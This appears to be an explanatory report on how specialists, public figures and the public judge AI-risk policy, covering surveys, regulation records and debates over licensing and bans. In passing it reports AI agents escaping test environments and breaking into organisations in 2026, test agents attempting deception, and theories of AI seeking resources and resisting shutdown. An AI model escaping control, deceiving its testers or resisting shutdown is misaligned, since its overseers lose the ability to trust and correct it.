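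People may also demand more safety than any available measure can provide. A possible example is that, among practitioners who answered both questions, 61% gave an estimate of catastrophic risk at or above their own threshold. The survey's foreword describes this as a majority of respondents, but some respondents skipped a question. A later passage says that most believe the risk *exceeds* their threshold, but the 61% includes people whose estimate and threshold were the same.

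The practitioners' thresholds seem to be low. Only about one in four put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10% or more. If similar people answered both questions, at least 36% of them (61% minus 25%) gave a figure below 10% and still said it reached their limit. Someone who puts the risk at 4% and would accept 1% might welcome a law that halves the risk and still say the remaining 2% is too high.

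### Why a forecast is not a measurement

The Delphi panel's 44% reduction for dangerous capabilities is the difference between two opinions about hypothetical futures. Measuring a rule's effect would mean comparing what happened with the rule and without it. The distinction matters because medical trials have many times shown that treatments specialists confidently recommended were useless or harmful.

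Waiting until 2030 won't settle the question either. Suppose the panel's figures are exactly right. The chance of getting to 2030 without a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is 78.5% under business as usual and 88% with mitigations. If governments adopt the mitigations and nothing terrible happens, that result was likely in both cases. Somebody who began with even odds that the mitigations worked should then believe it with a probability of:

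0.88 / (0.88 + 0.785) ≈ 53%

Five years without a catastrophe would raise their confidence by only three percentage points, so researchers have to study more common outcomes, such as how often a model escapes from a test, how long a company takes to report an escape, or whether anyone obeys the rule.

Incident counts can mislead, because a law that requires incident reports should increase their number at first. A careless reader could conclude that the law had made AI more dangerous. It is also hard to judge a law by comparing states, because companies usually release the same model everywhere. A safety improvement made for California also reaches Texas, so the two states will look alike even if California's law worked.

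### What rules in force have achieved

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use some automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias each year and to publish a summary of the audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators looked for these summaries from 391 employers and found 18.

The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace a person's judgement and lets each employer decide whether its own tool does. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the rule. Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors reported that the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

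This evidence is about implementation, the first of the two probabilities. It suggests that a frontier AI law should define exactly whom it covers, and that a regulator should look for violations instead of waiting for complaints. It doesn't show whether the audits that did take place made hiring fairer.

Voluntary promises have a mixed record. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public disclosures from 16 companies to score them on the commitments those companies made to the White House in 2023. The average score was a little over 50%, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft. A company may protect its weights without describing how, so actual compliance is probably better than the scores indicate, but the public can't check protections that companies don't disclose.

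Italy's privacy regulator took a much stricter step in 2023 when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italy with other European countries and found a significant rise in the use of tools for getting round internet restrictions, so some Italians evidently kept using the chatbot. The block worked better as pressure on one company than as a way to keep millions of people off its product. OpenAI added privacy information and an age check before the regulator let the service return about a month later.

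None of these cases concerns catastrophic risk, and the laws that do are new. California's SB 53 has applied for less than a year. PPC Land reports that European lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2027, so nobody can measure their effects yet.

Lawmakers could make later rules easier to evaluate. If a rule covers thousands of employers or hospitals, a regulator can inspect a random half of them in the first year and compare the two halves, much as the researchers in Gujarat did with factories. There are only about five frontier developers, so chance differences between them would hide the rule's effect in such a comparison. A regulator could instead record how often each company's models break out of tests before and after the rule starts, using the same counting method throughout.

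## Why do specialists disagree about what to do?

Specialists have little evidence about what the measures achieve, so they have to judge them by what they expect to happen. They differ over how dangerous AI is, how fast it will improve, and how far to trust governments and companies. Two people can therefore oppose the same law for different reasons.

Suppose a licensing law would cost $2 billion. A competent regulator would halve the chance of a $100 billion accident, while an incompetent one would achieve nothing. Three specialists work out the expected benefit:

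| Specialist | Chance of the accident | Chance that the regulator is competent | Expected benefit | View of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 80% | $4 billion | For |
| Ben | 10% | 20% | $1 billion | Against |
| Carla | 2% | 80% | $0.8 billion | Against |

A near miss might persuade Carla, but Ben would first want to see the regulator do its job well. A pollster who asked only about the danger would probably count Ben as a supporter.

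### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% responded, and 111 people took part.

The specialists' answers formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

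This difference matters for policy. If AI is a tool, it makes sense to regulate the people who use it, as with cars. If it may become an agent that resists control, regulating users comes too late, and the rules have to bind developers before they build it. People in the "tool" cluster also tended to want AGI sooner.

Field asked for agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

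| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
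| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave fairly similar answers, while safety researchers' answers differed from both. But the safety researchers' averages are based on only seven people, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

The 77% in the last row (78% in Field's abstract) is less of a consensus than it looks. It is the share who agreed that researchers should be concerned, but 43% agreed that the risks are overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both, because the two shares add up to 120%. The two views are compatible, just as an architect can think that people exaggerate the danger of fire and still want every architect to plan for it.

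### Does knowledge cause worry?

Field also asked people how well they knew certain ideas from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the theory that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI trying to cure a disease and an AI trying to win at chess could both use more computing power, and both would fail if they were switched off. Each would therefore have a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, even if it didn't value its own survival.

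According to the abstract, only 21% of participants had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and the other 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

People who knew more about research on AI risk were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing this research. If so, a few good lectures might change many minds about policy. But the worry may have come first, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

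The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing the idea and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Knowing the idea had almost no correlation (0.09) with thinking that researchers should be concerned.

Even a stronger correlation could arise without knowledge changing anyone's mind. In a hypothetical group of 70 academics, 14 know the term, and half of each group, those who know it and those who don't, call the risks overstated. Ten safety researchers then join, all of whom know the term and take the risks seriously. The share who call the risks overstated falls to 29% among those who know the term and stays at 50% among the rest, only because the group now includes people who chose to work on safety.

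Field ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. The readers' opinions barely changed. This counts a little against the idea that knowledge causes worry, but five minutes of reading is very different from years of study. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

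People may also have considered an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the participants expected self-preservation drives to emerge, though most knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so sceptics could attribute that concern to a lack of knowledge.

Field published these results in January 2025, before AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026. Researchers now have actual incidents to judge, not just a theory about future agents, so a new survey might find a different split.

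### What most researchers worry about

Many AI researchers worry about other things. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports further results from the University College London survey, which ran in June and July 2024. The survey team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4.3% of those invited. The reported response rate is higher, at 7.6%, because it counts everyone who started the survey.

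One question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, including these:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a much more normal technology than the public debate suggests. The team recommends that policymakers work on harms that already concern people instead of speculating about future ones.

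The 3.4% is good evidence that few researchers put extinction first, but it doesn't show how many consider it a serious risk. In the AI Impacts survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues criticise for treating researchers as forecasters, at least 38% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more. Both results can be true, because a researcher can take extinction seriously and still worry more about something else.

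How the answers are sorted into categories matters too. "Existential risk", "alignment and control", "advanced AI" and "disempowerment" together make up as much as 10.4% of answers, about the same as malicious use. The total may be lower, because one answer could count in up to three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it required subjective judgement.

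The concerns specialists named seem to have depended more on how much progress they expected than on where they worked. Among people who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who didn't think it was inevitable were more likely to name hype, at 10% compared with 2%. Karanam found that about the same share of people in universities and industry named existential risk.

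The survey also shows why worry about misuse doesn't lead to a single policy. Two-thirds of respondents thought the creators of AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, which might suggest support for liability. Yet most also wanted advanced models to be open source, which would make them harder to keep from criminals. The survey predates the AI agents of 2026, so worry about controlling AI may be more common now.

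### Inside the companies and outside them

Specialists' views depended more on their employer when the subject was automated AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, and nine were academics. The team invited 182 people and looked for those who had thought about the subject, so the sample doesn't represent the whole field.

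Field and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The paper on comprehension audits puts the number at 14, so the total depends on how one classifies their answers. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that faster AI research would make every other AI risk worse.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from existing models to automated research. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as AI's inability to come up with important new ideas. The interviewees offered several explanations for this divide:

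- Company staff see progress at first hand and remember earlier objections that turned out to be wrong.
- People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to leave universities for AI companies.
- Companies have to impress investors, while academics gain respect by criticising. One said that raising such ideas in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

If company staff are more worried because they have better evidence, lawmakers should give their views extra weight. If people who were already worried choose to work there, lawmakers can learn much less from the companies' apparent consensus. Tracking people's views as they change jobs would help to separate the two explanations, since better evidence should change their minds only after they join.

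Events since the interviews favour the company researchers. One of them assumed that the length of task AI could complete would double every four months, and guessed that it would reach 40 hours after five more doublings, which implies about 20 months, or spring 2027. This forecast looks roughly on course, since as of December 2026 AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A PhD student had doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, but in October 2026 Anthropic reported that an internal model had, with no human input, found the core of a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem.

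Interviewees who agreed about the danger still disagreed about red lines. Some feared that a limit set too early would stop useful work and one set too late would be useless. One called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all interviewees favoured some form of transparency, though only five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. Support for transparency makes sense among people who can't predict when the danger will begin, because they need information before they can choose a threshold.

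The information would have to cover what happens inside companies. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep their best research models for themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release.

### Disagreement among the most worried

Leaders of the AI safety community are much more worried than most AI researchers. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential security estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. The median was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers had invited people who already worked on such risks, so a high figure was almost guaranteed. Some respondents thought disempowerment was much more likely than extinction, and one put extinction alone below 10%.

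Their priorities were less predictable. About 73% wanted more community effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent dictatorship. On average, respondents wanted slightly less effort on preventing a takeover by AI itself. Some had read essays arguing for the first priority before they answered, which may have influenced them. Respondents may also have wanted less effort on AI takeover because they thought it already received enough attention, not because they thought it was unlikely.

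Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. When respondents chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical safety research. Advocacy and policy were more popular. So even people who share an unusually high estimate of the risk disagree about whether extra money should go to technical research or to advocacy and policy.

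A specialist's field can shape their policy views as much as their forecast does. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most of the American security practitioners surveyed in 2026 expected AGI-like systems within a few years, yet almost as many leaned towards speed as towards safety. People who watch foreign rivals for a living may see fast progress as a reason to hurry, while a safety researcher sees it as a reason to slow down.

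### The case for treating AI as normal

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think policies built around superintelligence would do more harm than good. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society a great deal, but over decades, and to remain a tool that people can control.

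Some specialists argue that companies may invent AI methods quickly, but people and organisations adopt them slowly. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electricity had still done little to raise productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours. If the harm comes mainly from adoption, governments have time to see problems appear and regulate each use.

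Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would give dangerous power to a badly behaved AI. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be returned to the manufacturer long before anyone let it run a factory. They accept that an AI might behave well only until it gained power, but consider deception an engineering problem that better AI can help solve.

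The incidents of 2026 weaken part of this argument, because the agents broke into real organisations before anyone had trusted them with important work. But staff contained the damage and changed their procedures, so the incidents don't show that people can't control AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are personal judgements, too weak to justify restricting people's freedom. An insurer can count car crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds of a hand, but nobody has comparable data or an exact model for AI catastrophe. This is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between estimates of 10% and 20%, but a less convincing reason to wait, since a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess about the risk.

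Some specialists especially oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licensing or a ban on open models. When a criminal asks a model for a persuasive email, nothing in the request shows whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so these specialists would rather strengthen the filters that catch fraudulent emails. They also fear that a few licensed companies would gain too much power, and that one flaw in a widely used model would expose everyone who relied on it.

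In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs but not their view of safety, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its makers don't expect. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for the slow process of adoption. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

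They add that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can't gain much time. They prefer to spend on resilience, for example by helping hospitals and schools find flaws in their software. But they accept that testing before release might help by giving defenders time to fix those flaws. Even a few months could be valuable if defenders used them for this.

Trust in government complicates both positions. Narayanan and Kapoor do not trust officials with the power to decide which models people may use. But resilience requires many agencies to spend money sensibly and work together, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this. Someone like Ben, who doubts that a regulator would be competent, should doubt both approaches.

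### What both sides accept

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a rapid rise to superintelligence, disagrees with them mainly about how fast AI will advance. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years. It argues that the resulting systems would be so capable that today's arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. A government that waited to see the harm before regulating would then be too late.

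Even so, members of both camps wrote a joint article in November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until it can do virtually everything that top humans can, and that it would stop being normal if it reached that level within a decade. They also agreed on several policies:

- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should check their models during and after training.
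- The law should give whistleblowers stronger protection and let outside researchers test models without fear of legal trouble.
- Governments should hire enough technical experts to follow what the companies are doing.
- Funders should support research on aligning and controlling AI.
- Current AI systems shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
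- Governments should watch for rapid improvements in AI that a company keeps secret.

Narayanan and Kapoor also hope for agreement on incident reports, early warning systems and defences against known risks. None of these measures requires settling the argument about superintelligence first. They are close to what specialists endorsed in 2023 and what the 25 interviewees preferred in 2025.

Some other policies don't allow a compromise. Open models spread power more widely, which helps if the main danger is a few people controlling AI. But nobody can recall them after release, which is a problem if the main danger is AI escaping control. A rule that only partly restricts open models might not prevent either danger.

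The joint article also contained forecasts, and one has already failed if mathematics counts as science. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and the 3-SAT result came more than two years before then. But the economy has changed much less than AI's abilities have. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between fast invention and slow adoption.

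The policies both camps accept would mostly produce information, and the camps might still disagree about how to respond to it. If an auditor reported that a company's AI had doubled the speed of the company's research, members of the AI Futures Project would probably see a reason to slow down immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor might want to know whether the faster research had led to anything dangerous outside the laboratory. A law could reduce this problem by stating in advance which findings would trigger closer inspection and which would stop the work, but lawmakers would then have to agree on thresholds, which also divided the interviewees.

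## How does the advice of public figures compare with expert opinion?

Most people hear about AI policy from politicians, company heads and authors, not from the specialists in the surveys above. Public figures' advice can be fairly compared with expert opinion only if specialists have been surveyed on roughly the same measure. There is a roughly matching survey for a ban on superintelligence, but none for licensing.

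The best-known public figures range from much stricter than most specialists to much looser:

| Public figure | Main advice | Compared with surveyed specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI | Stricter |
| Donald Trump | Stay ahead of China, with few rules | Looser |
| David Sacks | Rely on lawsuits and companies' own restraint | Looser on oversight |
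| Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk | Slow down together | Stricter than in 2023, perhaps close now |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Halt the race worldwide | Much stricter |
| Pope Leo XIV | Independent oversight, no lethal decisions by AI | Close |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | More safety research, conditional ban on superintelligence | Close on research, stricter on the ban |
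| Yann LeCun | Leave AI research unregulated | Probably looser |

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. "Congress should immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control," Casar said in a release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

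The ban would be permanent, and anyone who broke it could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. After that, companies would submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

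Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This is broader than the definition in news reports, which described the ban as covering AI that exceeds human abilities, and it would include AGI. Some of today's models might already qualify if mathematics, programming and scientific questions count as a broad range. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits such as the ability to deceive people. The British government's test agents attempted such deception in 2026.

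Specialists' support varies a lot between the parts of the bill. A federal Department of AI was the most popular choice among the computer science professors Generation Lab surveyed in 2023, though only 37% chose it. No survey shows how many specialists want approval before release. The ban is much stricter than what most AI researchers favoured in the 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. About 70% opposed halting AGI research until there was a way to control it fully, and the bill's ban would continue even after one was found.

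The pause could also be long. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after President Bush signed the law creating it in 2002, but it mostly merged existing agencies. An AI department would have to hire technical staff and write rules from scratch.

Some specialists support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes endorsements from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Like signatures on an open letter, these endorsements don't show how many of the employees' colleagues agree. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

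Sanders has campaigned against large corporations for decades and also wants a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The bill came out weeks before an election. These are reasons to check its claims carefully, but they don't affect how dangerous superintelligence would be.

### Trump and Sacks

President Trump has been less consistent. On 13 September he told reporters that people warning about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

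On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Bloomberg reported the word as "robust" instead of "globalist", which would mean that he opposes all strong rules, not only international ones.

Trump wants less regulation than most surveyed specialists do. Only 3% of the professors surveyed in 2023 thought the private sector was the best regulator, and 80% of the European panel disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation. Trump is closer to specialists on talks with China. The administration has agreed to a channel for AI incidents, and 72% of the security practitioners who answered questions on nuclear weapons supported confidence-building measures.

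Trump's main argument is that whoever wins the AI race wins everything. He told the United Nations that the United States was leading China "by a lot", Roll Call reported, in the same week that Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. Stanford's AI Index shows a three-point gap between American and Chinese models, which suggests a smaller lead. A large lead would give the United States room to slow down. Trump had political reasons to play down the danger, because an election was coming and AI investment was helping the economy.

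David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI adviser until March and now chairs the president's council on science and technology. In mid-September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He opposed an approval process and a waiver from competition law, and argued that product liability and market pressure already constrain the companies. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

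Sacks is right that companies can slow down without a new law, but at moderate levels of risk each still gains by racing, whatever its rivals do. Nobody has asked specialists to choose between liability and an approval process, but most of them want stricter oversight in general than leaving safety to developers. Sacks's career investing in technology companies may explain a dislike of approval processes, but the warning about a "cartel" deserves an answer, because companies that agree to slow down could also agree to keep prices high.

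### How company heads changed their advice

Sam Altman of OpenAI has changed his position most visibly. On 16 May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". On 8 May 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 he publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down.

New evidence could justify each change, but OpenAI's interests also changed. In 2023 it was well ahead, and a licensing requirement would probably have burdened its smaller rivals more than OpenAI itself. By 2025 it had strong competitors in China and the United States, and they could have overtaken it while it waited for approval.

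Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been more consistent. "We can't afford the same delay with AI," he told the *Guardian* in October 2023, referring to the slow response to climate change. In January 2026 he expressed support for a pause if every other company and country joined in. That condition is very unlikely to be met, so a company head risks little by offering such support.

Elon Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and started a rival AI company, xAI, that same year. A pause would have given a newcomer time to catch up. But on 26 August 2024 he wrote that California "should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill", which would have applied to xAI too, and in 2026 he backed Amodei's call.

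In 2023, a general slowdown was a minority position among AI researchers, with 35% preferring slower progress. A hard-to-trace survey from November 2026 suggests that more than half now want to slow or stop frontier development. If so, the company heads now agree with most researchers. But their companies have accepted looser terms. The White House accord is voluntary, and OpenAI has reportedly worked against mandatory audits, which go only a little beyond what specialists endorsed in 2023.

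### Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They want an international agreement that would move powerful chips into monitored data centres and ban the publication of research on more efficient AI. They suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the best 2024 chips without monitoring. By the earlier estimate of an H100's speed, eight such chips could perform about 10^23 operations in a year, so they would take about ten years to break the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

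They accept that enforcement might require force. In *Time* on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

No surveyed group gives a risk estimate close to Yudkowsky and Soares's. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, even assuming that machines would outperform people at every task. People due to attend the 2026 summit on existential security gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing a narrower case, superintelligence built with current methods, but that can't account for most of the gap.

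Yudkowsky and Soares's policy depends less on certainty than the title of their book does, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 25% could also want a halt. The security practitioners raise a harder objection, because they rated international coordination the least effective kind of measure. Yudkowsky and Soares work for an organisation that raises money to prevent this disaster, and they are selling a book about it. However, Yudkowsky held much the same view for many years before it attracted a large audience.

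### Pope Leo XIV

Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) of his papacy, on 25 May 2026. Excerpts in The Tablet's *‘The human person risks being reduced to a cog in a machine’* call for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and a political system that doesn't give up its responsibility. Independent oversight is close to what specialists support, though the passage doesn't specify who would oversee AI or what powers they would have.

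The Pope also called it "not permissible" to entrust lethal, irreversible decisions to AI, according to the Associated Press' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*. Among security practitioners, 56% would draw a red line against AI using lethal force without human authorisation. The Pope and the practitioners may have different reasons. A practitioner might accept autonomous weapons if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers, while somebody who thinks a machine should never decide to kill would still object, and survey results can't settle that moral disagreement.

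The Vatican doesn't sell AI, but it has contact with companies that do. According to the USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation, and Church leaders have been meeting with technology executives for nearly a decade.

### Three scientists who shared a prize

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, yet they give quite different advice.

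In a speech at the Nobel banquet on 10 December 2024, Hinton said of machines smarter than people, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control." He called for urgent research on the problem, which is close to the view of the 70% of AI researchers who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Hinton and Bengio went further than most of their colleagues when they signed the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025. Bengio argued then for finding out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a goal few specialists would object to.

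LeCun told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that "regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive", though he accepts rules for products that use AI. No survey separates rules for research and development from rules for products in quite this way, but specialists' support for risk assessments before training suggests that most would want some rules to apply earlier than LeCun does.

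Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all have a stake in the argument. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and has less to gain than the others. Bengio runs a nonprofit that develops safer AI and needs donors. LeCun worked for Meta in 2023 and has since started an AI company. These interests can't explain the whole disagreement, since Bengio could presumably have started a company too.

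### What the public wants

In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, publishing the results in April 2025. About 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Yet 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that regulation wouldn't go far enough than that it would go too far. So at least some experts were optimistic about AI and still worried about too little regulation. But respondents may have meant different things by "far enough", such as a reporting duty or a licensing requirement.

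More recent polls have focused on speed. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five of them:

| Poll (2026) | What people had to judge | "Too fast", "slow down" or "stop" | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, September | What companies should do about the speed of AI development | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Fox News, January | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
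| AP-NORC, September | Whether AI in the United States is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | Whether AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Whether companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety | 77% | Not published | Not published |

The AP-NORC poll is probably the best guide to the views of the whole adult population, because its 2,140 respondents came from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) also reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

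CBS and Quinnipiac asked adults what companies should do, within about a week of each other. Their results differ by 22 points, far too much to be due to chance. Wording probably explains much of the gap. Quinnipiac gave a reason for the cautious answers ("until their safety can be evaluated") but none for continuing, such as competition with China or new medicines. Its wording also made stopping sound temporary, and 30% chose to stop, compared with 12% in the CBS poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* therefore emphasised that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

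The choices on offer matter even more. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters who had to choose between pairs of policies. The ban in this survey would have stopped AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
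| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the same ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when the alternative was standards. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 42% chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. Those answers are consistent, since a person who prefers standards to the ban and the ban to no regulation would give both.

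In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This condition is very similar to the ban, which only 21% preferred to standards. It is easy for people to agree with a cautious statement when they aren't offered an alternative. The institute also recruited its respondents from online panels that people choose to join, so its margin of error understates the uncertainty.

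The polling firm Data for Progress found that 68% of likely voters supported the Sanders-Casar bill and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams. Voters could only support or oppose the bill, and many might have preferred mandatory standards if the pollsters had offered that option.

The public seems warier of speed than AI researchers were in 2023. Only 7% of adults in the CBS poll wanted companies to speed up, while 38% of researchers had preferred faster progress. The two surveys asked different questions, and some of the gap may have closed in the three years between them.

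### Do public figures exaggerate the danger?

Some public figures go beyond what specialists believe. On resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon wrote that many colleagues privately feared AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". In the forecasting tournaments mentioned at the start, the estimated probability of a far smaller disaster, about 800 million deaths by 2030, ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Those forecasts predate the summer's incidents, and colleagues can fear something they consider unlikely, but the gap is still very large.

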